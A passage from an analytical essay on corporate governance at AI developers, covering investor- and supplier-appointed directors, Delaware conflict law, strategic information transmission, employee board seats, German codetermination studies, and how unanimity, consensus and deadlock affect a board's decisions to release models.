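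A sponsor can also influence directors it did not appoint. One of the three funds, Cleveland Avenue, had chosen only one of Footprint's ten directors but held 26.4% of the votes. The court calculated that if shareholders with 80% of the votes took part in a meeting, Cleveland could win with just over a quarter of the other votes cast. Any director who wants to be re-elected has reason to care what such a shareholder thinks. Even so, the court decided Cleveland did not control Footprint, partly because other investors also held large stakes and an agreement fixed who could fill the board seats.

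### What the courts leave alone

Trados and Footprint went to court because some investors got a benefit that other shareholders did not. Judges rarely interfere in ordinary disagreements about policy. Gelter and Helleringer's examples are whether to close a factory, how hard to bargain with a union and how much risk to take. The business judgment rule, which one Delaware judge called "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates", protects almost any decision on such questions.

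Amendments to Delaware law in 2025 made even conflicted deals easier to defend, though they came too late to apply to *Guilbeau*. A conflicted board can now protect a deal by getting approval from a committee of at least two disinterested directors, provided that no controlling shareholder is involved. The committee must know the material facts, act in good faith and avoid gross negligence, but it doesn't need the power to veto the deal. Footprint's committee could only make recommendations, and Foley & Lardner think a court applying the new law would not automatically reject such a committee.

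Courts would probably apply their usual lenient review to a decision to release an AI model. If the release raises the company's value, all shareholders gain, so a director appointed by an investor would have no special benefit for a court to examine. A director appointed by a computing supplier might be treated differently, because the supplier would also sell more computing power. The law on conflicts of interest therefore protects shareholders from each other better than it protects the public from a decision that benefits all shareholders.

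Gelter and Helleringer conclude from the lack of enforcement that a company's interest is, in practice, whatever its board's deliberations produce, and that a board with different members would define it differently. If they are right, the interests of people a model might harm will count only if a director takes them up. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to weigh those interests, as Wachtell Lipton stresses, but the people at risk do not elect the directors and can't vote out one who ignores them.

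### The same conflict over releasing a model

Suppose an investor's stake in an AI developer is worth $10 billion. The board can release a new model now or delay it three months for further testing. Delay would let a competitor get ahead, but it would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would bankrupt the company and do $100 billion of uncompensated harm to outsiders. These figures are invented to show the structure of the decision.

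| | Release now | Delay three months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident | 2% | 0.5% |
| Investor's gain without an accident | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Investor's loss in an accident | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Outsiders' loss in an accident | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Investor's average result | +$2.74 billion | +$1.94 billion |
| Outsiders' average result | −$2 billion | −$0.5 billion |
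| Investor and outsiders together | +$0.74 billion | +$1.44 billion |

On average, releasing now leaves the investor $800 million better off than delaying, but delay is better by $700 million when everyone's gains and losses are counted. Even if the investor has estimated the danger correctly, release is the better choice for it because it cannot lose more than its stake. Delay would become the better choice only if the investor stood to lose about $63 billion in an accident, more than six times its stake.

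If the delay for testing reduced the investor's gain by less than about $200 million, waiting would be in the investor's own interest. Investor directors should therefore reliably support quick, inexpensive precautions, and the conflict should arise only over expensive ones.

Other sponsors would reach different answers. A lender gets the same interest whether the model is a modest success or a huge one, and could lose the whole loan in an accident, so its director would probably prefer to wait. Gelter and Helleringer point out more generally that higher risk shifts value from a company's creditors to its shareholders. A pension fund with shares in most large companies might also favour delay, because its other investments would bear some of the $100 billion of harm. Even venture investors are sometimes too cautious, as in the takeover example, where they wanted a safe $50 million and the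 company would have done better to gamble. To predict how a constituency director will vote on safety, it helps to know what the sponsor stands to gain and lose, and not only that it is an investor.

An independent director who faithfully serves the shareholders would weigh the decision much as the investor's director would, because the other shareholders also have limited losses and would also gain from the release. Replacing investor directors with independent ones can stop one investor from exploiting the rest, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to choose the delay. Directors have that reason only if they care about outsiders, either because the company's legal purpose requires it or because whoever chose them looked for people who would.

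### What activist investors' directors changed

Activist investors buy shares in a listed company and press for changes, often by getting their own nominees onto the board. They won 93 seats in the first half of 2023 and 74 in the first half of 2024. Because these investors usually want higher returns fairly soon, the effects of appointing their nominees are a rough test of how directors' strong loyalty to shareholders affects everyone else.

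Connelly, DesJardine, Shi and Sun compared companies where activists had appointed directors between 2008 and 2019 with companies that had no such directors. They measured harm to customers, suppliers, employees, business partners and local communities. For this they used assessments by agencies that rate companies' conduct, press reports of violations, and reports from regulators such as the US workplace safety and environmental agencies. According to a summary published by the Strategic Management Society in 2025, shareholders benefited quickly, while executives became less inclined to make long-term investments and reports of harm increased.

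Activists do not choose companies at random, so some of the harm might have happened without them. A company in a public fight with an activist may also attract more journalists, although that would explain the regulators' reports less well. The harms are mostly ones that occur often enough to count, so applying the result to a rare catastrophe requires assuming that pressure for quick results reduces spending on preventing both. That seems plausible to me as a matter of budgets, but the study did not test it.

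The activists' directors benefited shareholders in general, rather than one shareholder at the expense of the others. The harm fell on people who were not shareholders, much as in the model release example.

The harm was greatest when the director worked for the activist, and smaller when the activist nominated someone from outside its staff. This resembles the court's distinction in *Guilbeau* between an investor's employee and a director whom an investor had merely nominated. Activists might send their own staff to the companies where they want the harshest changes, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, both the law and the data are reasons to pay more attention to who employs a director than to who nominated them.

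### The case for giving investors seats

Sepe thinks the single duty to common shareholders causes harm of its own. The usual defence of that duty is that common shareholders get paid last, so every decision affects them and no contract could cover all the ways managers might fail them. Lenders and preferred shareholders have more limited claims, and in theory can write the protection they need into a contract.

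Sepe replies that this theory describes a company whose important information is public, whose assets comfortably exceed its debts and whose investors can sell quickly. But in start-ups and declining companies, managers know far more than anyone outside, there is little to recover if the business fails, and a worried investor may find no buyer. Such an investor needs someone on the board when circumstances change. If the law punishes that person for speaking up for the investor, the investor may demand better terms or refuse to invest.

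He would keep the duty to common shareholders as the default but let companies agree on something else. Gelter and Helleringer find the economic argument persuasive and extend it to employees. Workers may hesitate to spend years learning skills useful at only one company unless they have some say in how it treats them later.

The argument fits a small AI start-up better than it fits Anthropic, whose partners were willing to invest without a vote. Sepe's remedy also relies on the parties to a contract to protect their own interests. An AI developer's founders, investors and lenders could all agree to let directors favour their sponsors, while the people its models might harm would have no say. Sepe says his reform would benefit society as a whole, but that is harder to believe when much of the potential loss falls on people outside the contract.

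Directors appointed by investors can also check a founder whom nobody else is willing to challenge. In *Stephen Dalby v. David Kastner*, Vice Chancellor Cook describes Gabb Wireless, a company founded by Stephen Dalby that sells safer phones for children. Two investment firms led its first funding rounds and put directors on the board. Within about three years of the company's founding, those directors voted to remove Dalby as chief executive.

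Directors who depend on a founder for their seats would find it much harder to vote that founder out than directors appointed by investors would. At an AI developer, an investor's director might be the first to confront a chief executive who was hiding bad test results, since an accident could destroy the investment. But that director could also vote to remove a chief executive who insisted on an expensive delay. Giving investors board seats makes it easier to remove a founder, and whether that helps safety depends on the investors' reasons for doing so.

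One compromise is to let an investor nominate a director who does not work for it. Connelly and his colleagues recommend that companies dealing with activists press for this because, they argue, such directors feel less pressure from the activist and listen more to the company's long-term concerns. However, an outsider may lack the research staff and the large personal stake that Gilson and Gordon hoped to bring into the boardroom. A developer that wanted an outside director with research staff could pay for the staff itself and let the director, rather than the chief executive, decide whom to hire.

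## What directors with different interests tell each other

A research staff would help directors learn about the company from outside the boardroom, but directors also depend on what they tell one another. On a board with an investor, a computing supplier and a few executives, one director usually has information the others need, but may also have a reason to influence how the board uses it. As a result, the information can fail to reach the other directors even if nobody lies.

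### How much a biased director can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when one person knows a fact and another, who doesn't, makes a decision that affects them both. The speaker gives up nothing by talking, and the listener cannot check what the speaker says.

Suppose a new AI model's safety is scored from 0 (too dangerous for anyone to use) to 1 (safe for everyone). Before hearing anything, the board thinks every score is equally likely. It wants the breadth of the release to match the score, so a model scoring 0.4 would get 40% of a full release. A director from the computing supplier has seen the test results and always wants the release to exceed the score by an amount *b*. Both the board and the director dislike large misses much more than small ones, and their dissatisfaction rises with the square of the gap between the release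 they want and the one they get.

If *b* is 0.2 and the board believes exact numbers, a director who knows the score is 0.4 will say 0.6 and get the release the supplier wants. The board can foresee this and subtract 0.2, but the director can foresee that too and say 0.8. Exact numbers soon mean nothing, and the director can credibly convey only a rough range. Crawford and Sobel proved that when each side does the best it can given what the other does, the director in effect reports only which of several bands the score lies in.

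There are at most *N* bands, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Each band is 4*b* wider than the one below it.

| Extra release the director wants (*b*) | Messages the board can believe | Bands of safety scores | Share of the board's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
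| 0.25 or more | None | 0 to 1 | 0% |

The last column shows the board's uncertainty, measured as the average squared error in its estimate. When the conflict rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the board learns two-thirds less, and when the conflict is slightly larger still, it learns nothing.

With *b* at 0.2, the director can say either "dangerous" or "safe enough". The board responds to "dangerous" with a release of 0.05 and to "safe enough" with 0.55, the middle of each band. A director who knows the score is 0.1 would like a release of 0.3, halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. At any higher score, the director prefers to say "safe enough". An AI model that scores 0.15 therefore gets a release of 0.55, which is much wider than the board would choose if it knew the score, and wider than even the supplier wants.

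The supplier's director would do better on average by promising always to tell the truth, if the board could enforce that promise. Without enforcement, the director is tempted to exaggerate in each case, which leaves both the director and the board worse off.

The bands are narrow at the dangerous end of the scale and wide at the safe end, so a board should give more weight to a warning from the computing supplier's director than to a reassurance. The pattern reverses for a director who always wants a narrower release than the board does. If this director's interests differed from the board's by the same amount, the board could believe a report that an AI model scored above 0.9, but it could not tell a mild concern from a grave one. A director who opposes every release on safety grounds will therefore have trouble convincing the board that a particular release is unusually dangerous.

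These figures are the best case, because a board that expects to hear only propaganda may ignore everything it is told. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. But the theory leaves out some reasons for honesty. Directors meet for years, and those who mislead their colleagues can lose their trust. A director who lied about test results would also breach the duty of loyalty, though a court would rarely treat a claim as vague as "safe enough" as a lie.

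The most important assumption is that the board cannot check what a director tells it. If the director can show the test results and the other directors know the results exist, the others can ask to see them and treat a refusal as bad news. Sending the full results to every director before anyone summarises them would remove much of the problem, at least for directors who can understand them.

A second informed director can also help, depending on what they want. Lu (2017) extended the theory to several informed speakers who may observe the truth imperfectly. The listener still doesn't learn everything, but benefits from consulting people whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. This is a point in favour of a board with mixed sponsors. If a supplier's director and a safety advocate both lean only slightly, each can make the kind of report that would be least believable from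 the other. Two investors who both want a fast release are less useful to the board, however much they know.

### Why independence can cost a board information

In the supplier example, the informed person is one of several directors. On most boards, the chief executive knows the most, and the board's character affects how much the chief executive tells it.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) is about a board's two roles, advising and monitoring the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives the board better grounds for interfering. An independent board interferes more readily, so the chief executive has more to lose by informing it.

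As an invented example, suppose a chief executive gains 2 points from good advice and loses 10 if the board takes over a decision. Telling a friendly board about a problem raises the chance of a takeover by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 1 point, so the chief executive speaks up. Telling a tougher board raises the chance by 30 percentage points, for an expected loss of 3, so the chief executive stays quiet. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, the chief executive reveals everything until the board's independence passes a certain level, and nothing beyond that.

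In their analysis, the best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive minds interference. If the chief executive doesn't much mind, a fully independent board hears everything and uses it well. If the chief executive minds more, shareholders gain by choosing a somewhat friendlier board. If the chief executive would tell the truth only to a very tame board, shareholders may do better with a fully independent one that relies on what it can find out for itself, but only if it has a reasonable chance of doing so.

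The case for a friendly board is weaker for safety oversight than for shareholder value. Adams and Ferreira consider what maximises the company's value, and in their analysis shareholders accept laxer monitoring in return for better advice. If an AI developer's board did the same, people outside the company would bear much of the harm from lax monitoring and get little of the benefit from better advice. A chief executive about to release an AI model may also want permission more than advice, and would then have little reason to share bad news even with a friendly board.

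Their practical advice is more convincing. They argue that adding independent directors improves governance only if the board also gets better access to information. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American law required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements, which gave directors more reliable information. A developer's board could require a similar signed statement about safety tests, including the ones that went badly.

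Another remedy is to divide advising and monitoring between separate boards, as Germany and some other countries do. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers without giving the monitors information they could use to intervene, provided the advisers keep it to themselves. OpenAI has two boards, but there is little separation between them because they share most of their members. The Foundation therefore hears most of what the company's directors hear, and an executive who fears the Foundation's power has the same reason to be guarded with both boards.

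Adams (2009) looked for signs of this behaviour in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, which surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies and received 628 replies. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. Those who saw their job mainly as evaluating management participated less in board discussions. Both results fit the theory, though chief executives may simply seek advice from directors who already know a lot.

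The directors gave an average score of 4.8 out of 6 when asked whether management told them enough about a recent strategic decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because directors wouldn't notice the absence of information they never knew existed. Directors also tended to say that the board made the final strategic decisions, while chief executives describing the same boards tended to say that management did.

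### What employee directors could add

Employees can tell a board things that its chief executive would rather leave out. *Sustainable corporate boards with employee representation* (Baechler, Boco and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this makes it worthwhile to give employees board seats.

In Baechler and colleagues' theory, a board of shareholder representatives, executives and employees chooses between two projects by majority vote. The safe project always pays, but only after two years. The risky one pays the same amount after one year with probability *p*, and otherwise pays nothing. A director prefers the safe project if a dollar next year is worth at least *p* dollars to them today. If the risky project works 80% of the time, a director who values next year's dollar at 90 cents will prefer the safe project, but one who values it at 70 cents won't. They assume that employees prefer the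 safe project, since employees could lose their jobs if the company failed and would gain little from a quick success.

The project's payoff depends on what the directors know. Each group brings its own kind of information, and each extra seat for a group adds less than the one before. Executives know the most about the company, so their information has a value of 1 in the theory, and everyone else's is valued relative to that.

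Giving employees a third of the seats is best only if their information is worth at least 64% (16/25) as much as the executives'. At exactly 64%, with executives in the other seats, the formula makes the payoff 12% higher than under a board of executives alone. Giving employees half the seats would make it only 9% higher, because they would displace executives who know more. If the board also has well-informed outsiders, employees need to know even more to justify their seats.

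Employee directors can also change which project wins, but only in certain conditions.

- If shareholders and employees want the safe project but executives hold a majority and want the risky one, shareholders can give in, pay the executives to vote differently or replace some of them. Employee seats make replacement less costly, and this tips the result when shareholders are moderately patient.
- If shareholders want the risky project, employees can help to block it only when the executives also want the safe one. Shareholders must also be impatient enough to prefer the gamble but not so impatient that they would force it through.

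The second condition makes it less likely that a couple of employee directors could slow an AI developer down. If investors and the chief executive both want a quick release, the employees lose the vote.

Baechler and colleagues also find that when executives withhold information, outsiders and employees become more valuable as directors by comparison, and executives who withhold too much no longer deserve their seats. Adams and Ferreira instead recommend a friendlier board when the chief executive is secretive. They differ because Baechler and colleagues treat the amount that executives withhold as fixed, whereas Adams and Ferreira let it grow as the board gets tougher. The second assumption seems more realistic, although shareholders who can credibly threaten to replace an executive may get the truth anyway.

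The theory also assumes that employee directors are honest. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, a director who always prefers the safe project has a motive to exaggerate the danger of the risky one, so the other directors will discount what that director says.

### What happened in German companies

A change in German law allowed economists to study the effects of employee board seats. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Parliament then abolished the rule for companies founded on or after 10 August 1994 that had no more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Politicians reached this last-minute compromise in late May, so founders had little time to plan around the date.

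*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Among the smaller listed companies with available board records, workers held 29.9% of the seats in the older group and 3.0% in the newer one. To rule out effects of a company's age, the paper makes the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

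Employee seats had no detectable effect on how much companies paid comparable workers. The estimates were close to zero and ruled out a gain above about 4%. Employees did not take a larger share of what the company produced, and companies with employee directors were no more likely to close. Output per worker was 2% to 8% higher, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial fall.

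Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employee directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed capital, such as buildings, equipment and patents, per worker. That estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. In a later summary of their research, Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, say only that such companies have "if anything, slightly higher" capital intensity. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers on boards would consume the company's assets and frighten investors away. The study is good evidence that a minority of employee directors does not deprive a company of investment, and weaker evidence that it increases investment.

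Older studies of larger German companies were less favourable. Gorton and Schmid reported a 31% discount in *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), up from 26% in their earlier draft, *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (2002). Baechler and colleagues also cite Fauver and Fuerst, who found that a moderate number of employee seats can raise a company's value.

The 1994 comparison gives much better evidence of cause and effect, because a company's founding date decided which rule applied to it and could not change afterwards. German companies must give employees half the seats once they pass 2,000 employees, but headcount depends on how well a company is doing and on what its board decides. Companies on either side of that line may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to who sits on the board.

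But the better study does not refute the older one, because they made different comparisons. Jäger and colleagues compared boards where employees held a third of the seats with boards where they held none, mostly at companies with fewer than 500 employees. Gorton and Schmid compared boards where employees held half the seats with boards where they held a third, at large listed companies. Perhaps a few employee directors do no harm but many reduce the share price, as Baechler and colleagues' theory would suggest.

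Jäger and Schoefer offer three reasons why the effects are so small. Shareholders can always outvote employee directors, many European companies already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law may already deal with the problems that board seats would address. Jäger and Schoefer found small gains in pay and larger ones in productivity in Finland, where a 1991 reform gave workers a right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, and usually agree to share information rather than power. If that explains the gains, much of the benefit of an employee seat may come from what the employee tells the other directors, and little from the vote.

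None of this research measured safety. The German studies did not count accidents, defective products or harm to the public, or check whether boards with employee directors learned of dangers sooner. Higher investment could mean better safety equipment or just a bigger factory. Employees also have a more direct interest in preventing accidents that would injure them than in preventing harm to strangers.

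### A seat for an AI developer's researchers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its staff a board seat. The argument for one is that the people who test an AI model for dangerous abilities may understand the results better than the chief executive does, and so would easily pass Baechler and colleagues' 64% test on this subject. They could also tell the board when an executive's summary left out an awkward result.

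Baechler and colleagues acknowledge that employees who hold shares may favour risky strategies, and at AI developers such holdings can be worth far more than a salary. OpenAI's staff, for instance, were waiting to sell shares when they threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal in 2023. In the example of the three-month delay, an investor with a $10 billion stake gained $800 million more on average if the company released at once. At the same 8%, a researcher with $2 million of shares would give up about $160,000 by supporting the delay.

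A researcher who warned the board anyway would be unusually believable, because the warning would cost them money. The board is less likely to learn of moderate concerns, as with the computing supplier's director. A developer could reduce the conflict by requiring an employee director to sell their shares and paying them a fixed fee. But the colleagues who elected the director would still own shares and could choose someone else next time.

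Who votes also matters. If all staff elect the director, engineers and salespeople will probably outnumber those who test for dangers. If only the safety researchers vote, the director will arrive with a reputation for caution, and the rest of the board may discount the director's warnings. A seat for the safety team would work best if its holder had sometimes argued for a release.

An employee director also works for the chief executive whom the board is supposed to supervise. The Delaware court in *Guilbeau* treated an executive as conflicted partly because opposing the deal might have cost him his job, and a researcher would be at greater risk of dismissal. French law gives employee directors special protection against dismissal, and a developer could write similar protection into the director's contract.

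A developer can get some of the benefit without giving the people who run its tests a board seat, by letting them send their results straight to the directors and answer questions with no executive in the room. These testers would still have shares and opinions that might bias them, but the board could ask an outside tester to check the results.

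## What consensus does to a board's decisions

Even when every director has seen the full test results, the way a board reaches its decision can determine whether an unsafe AI model is released. Many boards say they decide by consensus, but people use the word for three things. The first is a unanimity rule, under which one vote against a proposal defeats it. The second is a majority rule where the board keeps talking and puts off the vote until nobody objects, as the executive board of the International Monetary Fund usually does. The third is actual agreement, where directors have argued the question through and the doubters have changed their minds.

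The minutes may say "approved unanimously" in all three cases, but only real agreement suggests that the directors found the proposal convincing.

*Time to vote majority rule off board* (2023) argues that boards should seek "qualified consensus" instead of relying on majority votes. It focuses on the lone director who thinks a proposal is fundamentally wrong, not just second best, and whose objection counts no more in a vote than a mild preference. The complaint is fair, but whether consensus protects the objector depends on what happens when the board can't agree.

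### One release decision, seven directors

Suppose a board of seven must decide whether to release a new AI model. Each director studies the evidence separately and reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the board makes the right decision when all seven vote honestly, and when three always vote for release because their sponsors want it.

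| Votes needed | Unsafe model stopped, all honest | Safe model released, all honest | Unsafe model stopped, three biased | Safe model released, three biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 to release | 87% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| 5 of 7 to release | 97% | 65% | 65% | 92% |
| 7 of 7 to release | Over 99.9% | 8% | 99% | 24% |
| 7 of 7 to stop | 8% | Over 99.9% | 0% | 100% |

A majority vote of honest directors is more reliable than any one director's judgment, because the directors who are right usually outnumber those who are wrong. But if three of the seven directors are committed to release, management needs only one more vote. The board then stops an unsafe model only if all four of the others spot the danger. If each independently has a 70% chance of spotting it, that happens 24% of the time (0.7 to the power of 4).

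If all seven directors must agree to release a model, unsafe models almost never get through, and biased directors can do little to change that, but an honest board also blocks 92% of safe models. If all seven must agree to stop a release, the board almost never stops one, and a single sponsor's director can ensure that it never does.

Requiring consensus is therefore a safeguard when the board must agree to proceed, but a danger when it must agree to stop. A board's habits may matter more than its written rules. If managers set a launch date and go ahead unless the directors intervene, release is the default. A safety committee that can halt a model, but acts only when all its members agree, is in the bottom row of the table.

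Whether a stricter rule is better depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one. Suppose one in ten of the models that reach the board is unsafe. For every hundred models, an honest board that required five votes instead of four would stop about one more unsafe model and block about 20 more safe ones. That change is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is at least 21 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Going from five votes to all seven is worthwhile only if it is nearly 180 times as bad. A blocked model can often return after more testing, so blocking a safe one may only delay its release, which favours stricter rules.

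### When all the directors are wrong together

These figures assume that directors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same summary from management. Suppose the summary hides the danger of one unsafe model in five, and every director misses it. If each director spots 87.5% of the other unsafe models, each still spots 70% overall.

A majority vote now stops about 80% of unsafe models, down from 87%. The unanimity rule now lets through one unsafe model in five, up from about one in 4,600. Giving more people the power to object helps little if they all miss the same problem. Sending directors the original test results, or paying an outsider to test the model, may therefore protect the public more than a stricter voting rule would.

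### Voting against one's own judgement

A unanimity rule can also change how people vote. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must all agree to convict. Under this rule, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted to convict, and in that case the others have presumably seen good evidence of guilt. A juror who reasons this way may vote to convict despite having doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can then produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

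The same reasoning applies to a release that needs every director's consent. Suppose a board began with no view either way, and one director has concluded from the evidence that the model is unsafe. That director's vote matters only if the other six favour release. If those six are voting on their own evidence, the odds are about 69 to 1 that the model is safe, so the director has good reason to vote for release too. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer reflect their own evidence.

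In equilibrium, where no director could do better by changing only their own vote, directors who think the model is unsafe vote to release it 70% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, a board of seven then releases 19% of unsafe models and only 52% of safe ones. If directors voted honestly and the majority decided, the board would release 13% of unsafe models and 87% of safe ones. With eleven directors, the unanimity rule would let through 21% of unsafe models.

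These results assume that directors consider the two mistakes equally bad. If they thought releasing an unsafe model was nine times worse than blocking a safe one, they would release only about 0.5% of unsafe models and 16% of safe ones. Much of the protection that seems to come from the unanimity rule therefore depends on how cautious the directors already are.

People sometimes vote against their own information when a decision must be unanimous. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six to decide a problem like a jury's, by majority or unanimously, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory of strategic voting predicted these individual votes well, but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately. It is uncertain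 how far these results apply to boards. Adams (2017), in *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, argues that directors differ from most people in important ways and would probably make different choices in a laboratory than students do.

Discussion before the vote ought to help, because if the seven directors honestly shared their conclusions, they would all be voting on the same evidence and the voting rule would hardly matter. But directors with different sponsors have reasons to exaggerate, as Crawford and Sobel's theory showed. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends the unanimity rule by considering communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. However, *Judging the jury vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that a unanimity rule doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

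### What a unanimous vote tells outsiders

Outsiders who see a unanimous vote cannot easily tell whether the directors agreed or deferred to the chief executive. Consider a board of seven with a one in ten chance that all the directors approve whatever management proposes. Otherwise, they vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. If half the models they consider are unsafe, a model released by a 7–0 vote has a 63% chance of being safe. After a 6–1 vote the chance is 99%, because the objection shows that the directors were not all deferring to management. After a 4–3 vote it is 70%, which is still higher than after a unanimous one.

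*When consensus acquits* argues that unanimity can be a warning sign in courts whose judges may have fallen under someone's control. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. An AI developer's board shouldn't reject a model just because every director likes it, but regulators shouldn't treat a long series of unanimous approvals as evidence of safety oversight.

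### When a biased director is worth having

A biased director deprives the board of an honest vote but may also bring useful information. *Consensus in diverse corporate boards* (Baranchuk and Dybvig, 2009) models bargaining among many kinds of director, such as a supplier's executive, who is neither independent of the company nor controlled by its management. It defines a consensus as an outcome consistent with directors being able to settle any disagreement by majority vote. In this model, when a board is large and its members are not too diverse, a new director's information matters more than the director's effect on the bargaining.

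If one director on the board of seven always votes for release, a majority rule stops 74% of unsafe models instead of 87%. The board gets back to 87% if that director's knowledge helps the other six to be right 78% of the time instead of 70%. Someone who knows how the company trained the model might well manage that. With three such directors, the other four would each have to be right 97% of the time to reach the same figure. So one well-informed constituency director can be good for safety, but three probably can't.

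Baranchuk and Dybvig also recommend that outsiders hold a supermajority of seats. They warn that heavy legal penalties can weaken directors' incentives when a board's performance is hard to measure. A board's success at preventing rare catastrophes is among the hardest parts of its performance to measure.

### How pressure to agree affects discussion

In a survey Lorsch and MacIver published in 1989, 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they didn't want their peers to think them incompetent or uninformed. Malenko (2010) asks in *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* whether this pressure to conform always makes decisions worse.

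In her theory, each director knows something relevant to the decision. Before the vote, a director can either explain it to the others or keep quiet and just vote. Explaining takes effort, which may include studying the papers in advance and preparing a case. Directors also dislike voting differently from their colleagues. If nobody explains anything, they tend to vote according to what they think the others believe, and the board may approve a proposal that they all privately doubt.

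But the same discomfort gives a doubter a reason to speak up early. A director who expects to give in at the vote can stop a bad proposal only by convincing the others beforehand. Malenko found that a mild dislike of dissent improves a board's decisions because the gain from better discussion outweighs the harm from distorted votes. When the dislike is strong, the harm can exceed the gain.

Bias can help for a similar reason. If the other directors know that the computing supplier's director favours release, they will expect that director to present any evidence for it, and will take silence as a sign that there is none. The director therefore has a strong reason to prepare a well-supported case. Directors in Malenko's model can make their information credible through effort, unlike the biased speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, who cannot prove anything.

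Both benefits depend on directors having the time and opportunity to persuade each other. After Enron collapsed, a US Senate report found that the company's directors had very little contact outside board meetings. Since 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required outside directors to hold regular sessions without executives. Malenko supports this rule because a director who asks for a special meeting may seem to distrust the chief executive, while a scheduled meeting doesn't give that impression.

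She also found that directors with less influence over a decision have more reason to explain what they know, because it will count only if others act on it. It is therefore often best for one director to decide and the rest to inform that person. By this reasoning, Zico Kolter may work harder to persuade OpenAI's company directors because he can attend their meetings but has no vote. The arrangement would fail if the voting directors had made up their minds before he spoke.

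### How a majority can keep a policy that nobody prefers

A divided board may be unable to act even under majority rule. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites survey figures in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues in the boardroom, and 30% had encountered a dispute that threatened the company's survival.

In their theory, a board can deadlock even when all the directors agree on which option is better. The board votes on whether to replace its current policy, knowing that another option will come up later. Every director benefits from a good policy, but each also has a favourite kind, which may be the next option. Directors hoping for their favourite may keep a bad policy for now, because their colleagues would be less willing to replace a good one later.

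For example, an investor's director, a computing supplier's director and the chief executive consider a new policy for testing AI models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the old policy is worth 0.3 to the company and the new one 0.6. Each director would gain a further 5 points from their own favourite kind of policy, which has a one in four chance of coming up at the next review. The option that comes up is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the board will adopt it if it is worth more to the company than the policy then in force. All three care twice as much about the period after the review as the period before it.

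| Average result for each director | Keep the old policy | Adopt the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company now | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Value to the company after the review, counted twice | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Private gain after the review, counted twice | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.14 | 2.96 |

All three vote to keep the worse policy. In general, the directors do this when

*pb* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

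where *b* is the private gain, *p* is the chance that a director's favourite comes up, *δ* is the weight on the later period, and *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the values of the old and new policies. In the example, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.95. The private gain would have to be at least 3.8 to cause deadlock, nearly four times what the best possible policy is worth to the company. The theory therefore needs very strong conflicts of interest. When the conflicts are that strong, directors may also replace a good policy with a worse one, for the same reason.

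Donaldson and colleagues' main example is Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017. The company went several months without one while its eight directors failed to agree. Bloomberg reported that some people thought Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor to improve his chances of returning. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew her name and said the board was "still too fractured" to make progress.

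A board avoids this kind of deadlock if most of its directors favour the same option, because they know they will get their way later. But they will also choose that option even when another would be better for the company. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shareholders are better off with a diverse board when directors' biases are small, and with a like-minded one when the biases are large. This may not hold for the public, because a majority that always favoured fast releases could do people outside the company more harm than a deadlocked board would.

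In the theory, a board deadlocks only when its directors care enough about future decisions. If they care only about the present one, a diverse board chooses the better option, because no biased group is large enough to win the vote. The claim that bargaining among constituency directors deadlocks a board is therefore most plausible for decisions with lasting effects, such as choosing a chief executive or setting the testing standard for all future models. It is less plausible for a decision to release one model, unless directors expect that decision to set a precedent.

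### What directors do when they disagree

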